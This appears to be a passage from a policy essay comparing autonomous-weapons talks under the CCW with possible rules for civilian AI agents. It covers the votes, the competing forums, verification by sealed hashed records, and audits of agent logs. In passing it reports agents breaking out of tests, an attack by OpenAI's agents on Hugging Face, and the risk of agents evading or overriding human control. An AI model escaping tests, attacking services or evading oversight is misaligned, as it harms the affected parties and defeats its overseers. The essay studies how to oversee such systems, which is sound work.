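Altman matched the commitment on evaluators within days of Amodei's essay, whereas the weapons talks took more than a decade to produce a non-binding text. A handful of executives can negotiate directly, without approval from a parliament. Their engineers have seen agents break out of tests, so they don't have to convince each other that the problem is real. A small group of developers could therefore agree quickly on shared testing standards or on how to isolate dangerous experiments.

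An agreement to stop selling fully autonomous agents would be harder, because each company would immediately lose revenue and have to trust its competitors to stop selling them too. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that do not adopt them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Competition law could also be an obstacle, because regulators tend to treat an agreement between rivals to withhold a product as a cartel. The companies would probably want a government to authorise or impose the agreement. Companies can also easily withdraw a voluntary promise, as Google did in a blog post in 2025.

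The group would also have to include the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these models trail the leading closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak. The Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for its Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. If the closed developers withdrew their autonomous agents, their customers could attach a scaffold to an open model instead, probably with somewhat worse results.

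According to figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there. Customers seem to use open models for large volumes of cheap work and pay more for closed models when quality matters. An agreement among the leading closed developers could therefore cover most of the spending on Vercel but leave out most of the traffic.

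Makers of open models would have little reason to join. They could say that they publish a model and the customer turns it into an agent, and they would gain business from any company that held back. Even a willing maker could not add an approval step to copies people have already downloaded. A few closed developers could still make unattended agents less convenient and keep the most capable ones off the market for some months, perhaps long enough for a legislature to act. Keeping fully autonomous agents out of use for longer would require a law that binds the businesses that run them as well as the companies that train the models.

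## Choosing a forum and a decision rule

Only a legislature or a treaty conference can make a law that binds the businesses running agents, and that body's voting rule determines how many opponents it takes to block the law. In the weapons talks, a single opponent is enough. In October 2026, 163 governments voted to urge the CCW to advance to negotiations on autonomous weapons, but three weeks later its members could not agree to put the word "negotiate" into the expert group's mandate.

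### From the first meetings to the set of elements

In 2017, after a decision at the 2016 review conference, the expert group replaced the informal meetings held from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles. It then had to develop a "normative and operational framework" before the review conference of December 2021, but it could not agree on a report, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*.

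The review conference did no better, ending "without a conclusive agreement" (Klare, 2022, *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*). The Japan Times (2021) listed Japan and the United States among the countries that had blocked progress towards binding rules. Neil Davison of the Red Cross called the result "a real missed opportunity" (quoted in Cyprus Mail, 2021), and his organisation used nearly the same words about the next review conference, five years later.

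In 2023, supporters of new rules, led by Austria, took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Its First Committee, in which all 193 UN members discuss disarmament, has voted on a resolution every autumn since.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the secretary-general on states' views |
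| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the set of elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument within the CCW |

Support hardly changed while the requests became more demanding. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the last two. Russia opposed all four. These resolutions are recommendations, so a large majority puts pressure on the CCW without obliging it to act.

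In November 2023 the CCW's members gave the expert group a new mandate to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the United Nations record of their decision. The chair explained in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* that this was the group's first three-year mandate and that members hoped he could finish before the end of 2025. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 countries took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

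The group adopted the set of elements on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* attributes the late finish to disputes over wording with states such as the United States and Russia, which prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

The CCW also decides procedure by consensus, so a state can hold up a meeting before it gets to weapons. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if other members restricted the role of observers, so the annual meeting had to proceed informally. The next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will, delegates skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

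### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026)). The conference had three main proposals for the expert group's next mandate. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 used the final document and the working papers to compare these proposals with the result in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

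| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal by Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair's proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The committee chair, Elmer Schialer of Peru, circulated his draft on 23 October, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

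*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article openly critical of the outcome, gives the most detailed account of the following week. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main terms were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. On Friday afternoon a new draft called the product of the talks a "framework protocol", a term nobody could quite explain, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols attached. Supporters of a treaty then gave up "protocol" for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and then gave up the presumption as well.

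At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still required the group to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", almost exactly the words Guterres had used on Monday, and by half past three the draft contained neither.

These talks took place behind closed doors, so Løvold had to rely partly on what delegates told him. The official document does not name the states that objected to the agenda (日本時事新聞), but the conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

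The final document, as quoted by Løvold, instructs the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The group must now write the instrument itself, whereas the 2023 mandate asked only for its elements. The new mandate does not specify whether the instrument will be binding or what, if anything, it will prohibit. The group has to examine how existing humanitarian law applies, which measures would help states to follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It must then recommend a legal form, which could be a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so any member can again veto a protocol in 2028.

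Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the decision a "significant achievement". Anews quoted her as saying that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". That is correct, but the states that blocked negotiations in November can still block a protocol.

### Where six governments stand

The United States argues for a non-binding document. In its working paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, it said that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. The point about revision is sound, but the one about speed is weaker because the American timetable allowed until the end of 2029 for a first version, two years after the seven states wanted a finished draft treaty.

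Russia opposes any new restriction on these weapons but wants the expert group to continue. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, it called the CCW the best possible platform and said that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. A state with a veto in one forum has an obvious reason to keep the subject there. Israel voted against the October resolution, as did the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the military powers that opposed the proposed negotiations.

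China has committed itself to less. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, and in October it abstained. Britain calls the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work. It wanted a mandate with broad support that preserved September's consensus, and its statement did not mention a treaty. Britain's position on procedure was therefore close to China's, though Britain had worked for a broader definition of the weapons.

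Austria wants a protocol that would "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". It told the preparatory meeting that another discussion mandate would not settle what the group had already failed to settle. Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama joined its proposal for a one-year negotiation. Panama had suggested cutting the group's meetings to five days a year if members would let it do nothing but repeat old discussions.

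### Counting the majority

By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 members (55%) supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Six countries outside the convention did too. Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots announced a higher count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Khaama Press reports about 100. If all of these were CCW members, they made up more than three-quarters of the convention. In the First Committee, 92% of participating governments voted in favor.

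These figures measure different things. The 70 governments had declared that the expert group's draft was good enough to start from. The 98 wanted binding law. The 163 called for negotiations on "an instrument", which a government could support while hoping for a non-binding one, so that figure overstates the support for a treaty. But even the 70 were a majority of the members, and under the consensus rule any one of the other 58 could block the proposal by objecting.

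With majority voting, the conference would probably have adopted Schialer's mandate and started negotiations on a protocol due in 2028. The one-year deadline might have failed because, according to Løvold, only about a dozen states supported it. A majority could also have put a ban on unpredictable weapons back into the text. The Red Cross told the conference that this ban had broad support but was missing from the set of elements, 日本時事新聞 reports. A ban on weapons that target people would have been much less certain, because no draft of the elements had included one.

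A vote would not have bound the losing side, because a CCW protocol applies only to states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 parties as of May 2026. Russia could have lost every vote in Geneva, stayed out of the protocol and kept its weapons. Under consensus, objectors can also stop the other members from using the CCW to write rules for themselves.

Article 8 of the convention offers a way around this. Any member may propose a new protocol in writing. The UN secretary-general then consults the other members and, if a majority agrees, convenes a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the required majority at 65, which the 70 states already exceed. Panama suggested in September that members explore this route.

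Article 8 solves only part of the problem, though. Under it, such a conference adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and states adopted the convention by consensus in 1980. A military power at the conference could demand consensus again. Some of the 70 might also hesitate to proceed over such a power's objections. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because it valued having rival military powers in the same forum.

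The General Assembly could also take over, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the conference negotiating that treaty. Its supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. But supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have only a set of elements, not a finished text.

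### The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions

Campaigners who want to leave the CCW have two precedents, the first of which is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign one. They wrote the treaty in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula. It could have blocked the treaty in the CCW until it got them, but in Oslo it failed to win enough support and withdrew. In December 122 states signed the ban.

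The campaign against cluster munitions followed a similar course. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many don't explode until someone picks them up. When the CCW's 2006 review conference would not agree to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. They adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008, 15 months after their first meeting. The CCW's members then worked on a weaker protocol, with American support. In 2011 about 50 states rejected it because it would have made some cluster munitions acceptable again. The consensus rule that had kept the CCW from negotiating a ban therefore also helped protect the stricter treaty adopted in Dublin.

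Both treaties changed what their members did. The states that joined the mine ban have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions treaty finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. Some evidence suggests the treaties also influenced outsiders. The United States never joined either treaty, but for years it hardly used either weapon. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016 after orders fell and the weapons became politically awkward to sell.

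The war in Ukraine showed the limits of that influence. Russia, which had joined neither treaty, used both weapons extensively. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending landmines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland also left the mine ban, with the withdrawals taking effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus. They had accepted the ban while they felt safe, but left when Russia, which had never joined, became more dangerous.

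A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face that problem sooner, because armies expect more from these weapons than they did from mines, and the states that opposed negotiations include some of the leading developers. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan's forces but not its neighbours' weapons.

A treaty without the military powers might still be useful to its members. It could stop them from buying the worst weapons and from exporting them or their specialised parts, and it could give allied armies a reason to design shared systems within the rules. It would also settle a definition that national laws could copy. However, much of the earlier treaties' effect came from stigma, and without comparable victims to point to, campaigners could put less pressure on countries that stayed out. The case for such a treaty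 is therefore reasonable but weaker than it was for mines.

### Who could make a rule for agents

A legislature could restrict civilian agents without waiting for a treaty, because it can bind companies that do business in its territory whether or not they consent. But no existing forum was designed to restrict full autonomy, and most of the forums now discussing AI cannot make binding rules.

The EU comes closest to a working forum. To change the AI Act, the European Commission has to propose an amendment, which then needs the support of a majority in the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither Germany nor France can block a law alone. The Act excludes military systems, but it binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and fines for prohibited practices can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

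The Act treats autonomy mainly as a factor to consider. An annex lists a model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use among the criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings extra duties to assess and reduce that risk. The Act does not forbid an agent to write and run its own code. Governments can also soften a binding rule after adopting it. Amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed its main high-risk duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They also banned AI that generates intimate images of people without consent, from 2 December 2026.

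American states can act faster. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, contains the closest existing description of what Mitchell and colleagues fear. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight" or that evades the control of its developer or user, if the harm amounts to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. But the law only requires developers to publish how they manage such risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties.

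A governor can veto a state bill, and Congress can override a state law with a federal one. In December 2025 President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A large state can still influence products sold everywhere, because developers may prefer to build one version of an agent rather than a different one for each state.

Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Each company decided only for itself, so nobody could veto the accord or can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". The reported commitments concern how companies supervise themselves, and none of them limits what an agent may do without approval.

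The US-China dialogue has only two members, each with a veto. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither side has announced a rule on autonomy. A narrow rule is conceivable, because in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement took one meeting and a few sentences, but it was a political statement about a decision neither leader wanted to delegate, whereas companies in both countries want to delegate office work.

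No state can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions are not binding. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, over American objections. The panel assesses evidence and does not make rules. Governments can discuss its findings at a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Military AI is outside the mandates of both the panel and the Dialogue. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council in September. The Council can impose binding obligations, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, can veto them.

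| Forum | Who can block a rule | Whom it binds | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, a majority in Parliament, or at least four governments with more than 35% of the population | Companies selling or using AI in the EU | A factor in assessing risk, no general limit |
| US state laws | The legislature or governor; Congress can override | Companies covered by that state's law | In California, part of the definition of catastrophic risk |
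| White House Accord | Each company, for itself | Nobody legally | No reported limit |
| US-China dialogue | Either government | Nobody so far | No announced rule |
| UN General Assembly | No single state | Nobody legally | No rule for civilian agents |
| UN Security Council | Any permanent member | All UN members, if it uses its binding powers | No rule for civilian agents |

The EU and the American states are the two forums that can already bind companies, and a single opponent usually cannot block a rule in either. But their reach is limited. If the EU banned agents that run their own code without approval, a developer could withdraw them there and keep selling them in Texas or Singapore. European businesses would then raise the Japanese newspaper's objection to a weapons protocol, that the rule restrained only those who accepted it. They could also escape the rule more easily than the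 Baltic states escaped theirs, because a company can move its computing work abroad.

### Two years of drafting and the speed of agents

Diplomats have warned since at least 2021 that the technology is moving faster than their negotiations. In December 2021 the Swiss ambassador, Felix Baumann, said that it "risks overtaking our deliberations", as Cyprus Mail reported. In March 2026 the expert group's chair told Reuters that states could be "too late" if they wait (bdnews24 (2026)). The new mandate gives the group 20 days of meetings before it reports in 2028.

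Civilian agents could become able to handle much longer tasks within two years. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this length was doubling about every four months, while METR's longer record from 2019 to 2025 suggests about every seven. Over 24 months, the faster rate would mean six doublings, a factor of 64, and the slower rate about 3.4 doublings, a factor of about 11. An agent that can manage a 16-hour task at the start could therefore manage a task of roughly 1,000 hours at the faster rate, or half a year of work for one person. At the slower rate it could manage about 175 hours, or a little over a month of work.

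This is an illustration, not a forecast. Either trend could slow down or speed up, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones. The measure also doesn't capture how much freedom customers will give their agents, which is what a restriction would regulate. But even at the slower rate, negotiators in 2028 would be writing rules for agents quite unlike those they had seen when they started.

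Binding law can be quick or slow. The mine ban took 14 months from Axworthy's invitation to the signing ceremony. California's frontier law took effect about 15 months after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter one. The EU has been slower, even though its governments can outvote one another. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and companies will not have to follow most of its high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Removing participants' vetoes helps most when those who remain already agree on what they want, as the governments that went to Oslo did.

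## Checking whether a ban is kept

A state that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have given it up too. Altmann (2024) writes in *Verification Is Possible* that without this assurance, even honest governments would be tempted to hide a few weapons, because a government that secretly kept them could defeat one that had given them up. Autonomous weapons are especially hard to check, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine running different software.

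### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

Nuclear inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could tell one type of missile from another by its neutron emissions, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). No such measurement exists for AI. An inspector can find a drone's cameras, radio and weapon mounts, but these don't show whether its program waits for a person's approval before firing. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) gives the example of a weapon that finds, tracks and ranks targets by itself, then waits for an operator's "go" signal. Making it fully autonomous could be as simple as changing a software setting.

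Armed forces would probably not let foreign inspectors read their weapons' control software. Even if they did, the inspection would prove little, because the owner could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a software update can reach many weapons quickly and is far easier than building forbidden missiles or enrichment plants.

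A treaty could instead restrict features that observers can see and owners cannot easily change. Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missiles, including some with conventional warheads, because the warheads were harder to check than the missiles. Similarly, states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whether a person or software controls them. Altmann thinks a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and gun mounts. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when he wrote, and Russia and Ukraine have each fielded more than a million drones of all kinds. Such a ban would therefore take away weapons that armies already depend on.

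Controls on computer chips do not solve the problem either, because an autonomous drone needs only one cheap module. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that where AI development needs thousands of specialised chips, states could verify limits on it about as well as they verified nuclear agreements, if they prepared in advance. They would need, for example, affordable ways to inspect the hardware without exposing secrets.

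### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking for human control after an attack instead of looking for autonomy before it. The treaty would require a person to select each target and order each attack, and states would have to keep evidence that someone had done so. The scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The scheme would work as follows:

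1. The operator selects a target and gives the order at a console. The console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The operator's own state keeps this record. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time of the order.
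3. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fired and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console sends its hash and time stamp to this box over the radio link.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes are working and collect the hashes.
5. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks the state for the original record and calculates its hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack.

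The two time stamps should show that the order came before the shot, and the console's hash in the weapon's box shows that the console and weapon were in contact. Together, they would be good evidence that a command preceded the attack, but not that the operator had thought about it. Gubrud and Altmann wanted the treaty to require commanders to have enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment, which is a much higher standard than pressing a button. The record could help investigators test whether that standard was met, because they would see what was on the screen and how many seconds passed before the order.

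This scheme addresses the usual objection, military secrecy, by normally giving the treaty organisation only hashes, which would be useless to an enemy who stole them. The organisation would ask for originals only when they no longer mattered to the fighting, which Altmann thinks would take months but probably not much more than a year. The 2013 proposal also let a state reveal only selected details. Video of an attack can still embarrass a government for reasons unrelated to autonomy, such as civilian deaths, so a refusal to hand over a record would be suspicious but would not prove that a machine had chosen the target.

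Fabricated records are a more serious problem. A hash protects a record from later changes but cannot show that the record was genuine when it was made. The second box and the inspections would make a false record harder to produce, but Gubrud and Altmann acknowledged that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still needed to study cheating systematically. Weapons that destroy themselves when they strike are also harder to check, because the second box is lost with them. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, but this may not work if the enemy is jamming the link.

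The scheme also covers only weapons that states have registered. Gubrud and Altmann replied in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, and that large-scale testing is hard to hide. That is plausible for an uncrewed submarine or fighter aircraft but less so for small drones. Kallenborn (2025) notes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

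Kallenborn therefore recommends looking for signs of autonomy on the battlefield. Drones probably have no pilots if they react faster than a person could, or if hundreds of them adapt together to events. Investigators can also take apart the many drones that crash or get shot down. A drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly acted autonomously, while one without a chip designed for AI probably did not. These methods give clues more often than proof. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and a large group of drones may be following programmed routes. But these methods could reveal unregistered weapons, which sealed records cannot.

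Altmann considers the cost negligible, because armed forces already record their remote attacks, and sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. He adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting arms control. The outlook has not improved since he wrote. A duty to keep sealed records of every attack would go much further than a mention of "traceability", and states removed even that word from the set of elements in September 2026.

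### When arms control has succeeded

Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present and identified what the successful ones had in common. States must want the restriction, which depends on how horrible they think the weapon is compared with how useful it is. The restriction must also be practical. It must draw a clear line between what is banned and what is allowed, armies must be able to obey it in battle, and states must be able to see whether others are obeying it. Only a few states should have to cooperate for it to work.

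A weapon's military value matters most in their account. States have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause more suffering, because nuclear weapons give their owners a decisive advantage. The simplicity of the rule matters almost as much. Complete bans, such as those on poison gas and exploding bullets, have mostly lasted, but rules that allowed submarines or bombers to attack only some targets collapsed in wartime, as did the CCW's rules about where armies may lay mines.

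Almost all of these factors make a ban on autonomous weapons hard to keep. The weapons are useful, especially where jamming cuts radio links. States needed years to agree even on a description of them. Many countries can build them, and nobody can verify their software. The second tier of the two-tier approach also resembles the rules that failed, because it would permit a weapon but limit where, when and against what an army may use it.

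A complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be clearer and require armies to give up less military capability. It would still be hard to verify, since the same camera can recognise a soldier or a tank. But Scharre and Lamberth's criteria describe tendencies and do not rule out a treaty. They think blinding lasers would have had some military value, but states still banned them.

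### Treaties that work without inspectors

The blinding-laser protocol has no verification system, and neither do the bans on expanding bullets and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Armies have mostly obeyed all three. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates, suggests that the stigma of a ban may help explain why nobody, including states outside the protocol, has used blinding lasers in war. The ban's narrowness probably helped too, because it still lets armies dazzle an enemy temporarily.

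Members of the landmine treaty report on the destruction of their stockpiles and can investigate suspected violations, but they have no standing inspectorate. Campaigners fill part of the gap by publishing an annual survey of who uses, makes and stores mines. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* says the treaty helped bring about a "near-global cessation" of mine use, but that the trend has since worsened.

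Landmine Monitor (2025), the latest of those surveys, describes how the restraint is weakening. It reports that American deliveries of mines to Ukraine in 2024 broke a 32-year moratorium on exports and undermined the stigma against mines. It also found signs that Ukraine, a member of the treaty, had used mines again. Ukraine has tried to suspend its obligations during the war, but other members say the treaty does not allow this. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes the departures of the Baltic states, Finland and Poland as the largest group of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Better inspections would not have prevented these departures, because the governments left openly, out of fear of Russia.

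Scharre and Lamberth think fear of retaliation restrains armies in war more than stigma or law does. In the Second World War Germany used poison gas extensively, but never against a power that could respond in kind. Fear of retaliation can work without inspectors, but only if each side can tell when the other breaks the rule. Gas and mines leave characteristic injuries, and doctors can recognise laser damage to an eye, but a missile leaves the same crater whether a person or a program chose the target. Stigma also depends on detection, because campaigners cannot shame a government for an autonomous attack they cannot distinguish from a piloted one.

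The lack of inspectors is a poor reason to reject a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the treaty would need some way to expose violations. Keeping sealed records and examining crashed drones might be enough, even if neither method could catch them all.

### What an agent leaves behind

Whether a ban on civilian agents could be checked depends first on what it prohibits. Suppose it defines the banned agents by the permissions they are given, and forbids anyone to run one that executes its own code without a person's approval. An inspector would then need to know what code the agent ran and whether someone had approved it. A scaffold can record both, with the time of each step.

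Some laws require records of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and business users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties are not yet in force and do not cover most coding agents.

A log is useful only if an investigator knows whose log to read. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposed giving agents identifiers linked to the people or companies responsible for them. An agent that contacted a bank would present its identifier, and the bank could trace a suspicious payment to whoever was running the agent. The bank would have to require an identifier, however, because an agent using an ordinary web browser can look much like a human customer.

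Chan and his co-authors also wanted better ways to report incidents. California already gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such reports can prompt an investigation, but they are a poor measure of compliance with a ban on autonomy. An agent that worked all night without approval and did the job well would break the ban without causing an incident.

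Independent audits could find that kind of violation. Illinois adopted a law on AI audits in July 2026, and the White House Accord includes an external auditor. Whether an audit could enforce a limit on autonomy depends on what the auditor is allowed to see. An auditor who reads only a company's safety policy learns what the company intends its agents to do, and would need records such as a random sample of logs to learn what they did. Gupta and Reddie warn that companies can influence what gets audited and how when evaluators have to rely on interfaces the companies control.

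### Hosted and private agents

An agent that pays a company's invoices could be set up in three ways. The developer could run everything on its own servers. The company could write its own scaffold and pay to send requests to the developer's model. Or the company could download an open-weight model and run the whole agent on its own machines. The entries below are inferences from how these systems work, and assume nobody has deleted the records.

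| Where the agent runs | What records exist | Who holds them | What an auditor could establish | What would remain unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Requests, model outputs, code run, settings and approvals | The developer | Which code ran, and whether someone approved it first | Whether that person read the request |
| Customer's software, using a model through a paid interface | Requests, outputs and billing data; separately, actions and approvals | The developer holds the first group and the customer the second | From the developer, what the model proposed and when; from both, whether someone approved it | Without the customer's logs, what the software did and whether it waited for a person |
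| Open-weight model on private hardware | Whatever the owner chooses to log; traces at banks, websites and other outside services | The owner and those services | That a payment or login took place, but seldom whether an agent decided on it | Possibly the agent's existence, as well as its code and permissions |

In the first case, an auditor could see that the agent proposed a payment at 2:14 a.m. and that nobody approved it. In the second, the developer would see the model propose the payment and might later see a message that it had gone through. If that message came back within a fraction of a second, a person probably had not approved the payment, just as a drone's reaction time can reveal that no person was controlling it, but the developer could not be sure. Anthropic met this limit in its study of agents. In the third case, the bank would know about the payment, but only the company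 would know how it came about.

Hosted agents should be easier to check than weapons. A few developers hold most of the records, a regulator can order them to allow inspections, and no army's safety depends on keeping the records secret. But the records contain customers' trade secrets and personal data. Some developers also promise business customers not to keep their data at all, and a law would have to override those promises.

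Gubrud and Altmann's method could reduce the privacy problem. A developer could send a regulator a hash of its logs every day and produce the originals only when an auditor asked for a sample. Logs would also be harder to fake than in war, because the customer, the bank and the company that rents out the servers often have their own records of the same events.

Good records do not guarantee that anyone will check them in time, as OpenAI's late discovery of its agents' attack on Hugging Face showed. A yearly audit would be even slower. METR could still estimate afterwards how many agents had taken part, which would have been very difficult if the agents had been running on scattered private machines.

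Private agents may be harder to check than weapons. A scaffold can be a short program, and thousands of programmers know how to write one. An autonomous drone has to appear on a battlefield, where someone may shoot it down and examine it, while an agent that sorts a company's files may never contact anyone outside the company. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that satellites, energy records and data on chip imports can reveal large AI facilities but are limited in detecting software violations. None of these methods would reveal a single agent on an office server, but someone running thousands of agents at once would need more hardware and would be easier to notice.

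Strict checks on hosted agents could also push customers towards private ones. A regulator could limit this by inspecting the businesses that use agents as well as the developers that supply them. Banks and hospitals already have to show regulators some of their records, and those regulators could ask for an agent's log wherever the model runs. Small firms and hobbyists would mostly escape attention until a customer complained, an employee reported the agent or something went wrong.

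How reliably inspectors must catch violations depends on the reason for the ban. A state that secretly keeps autonomous weapons might win a war with them, so its rivals need a high chance of catching it. By contrast, a firm that secretly lets an agent pay its invoices only saves some wages. Legislatures pass tax and workplace safety laws knowing that inspectors will miss many violations, and a ban meant to reduce ordinary errors and fraud could work the same way. But Mitchell and colleagues are also worried about agents that override human control. If one such agent on a private machine could do serious damage far beyond the firm that ran it, catching most violators would not be enough.
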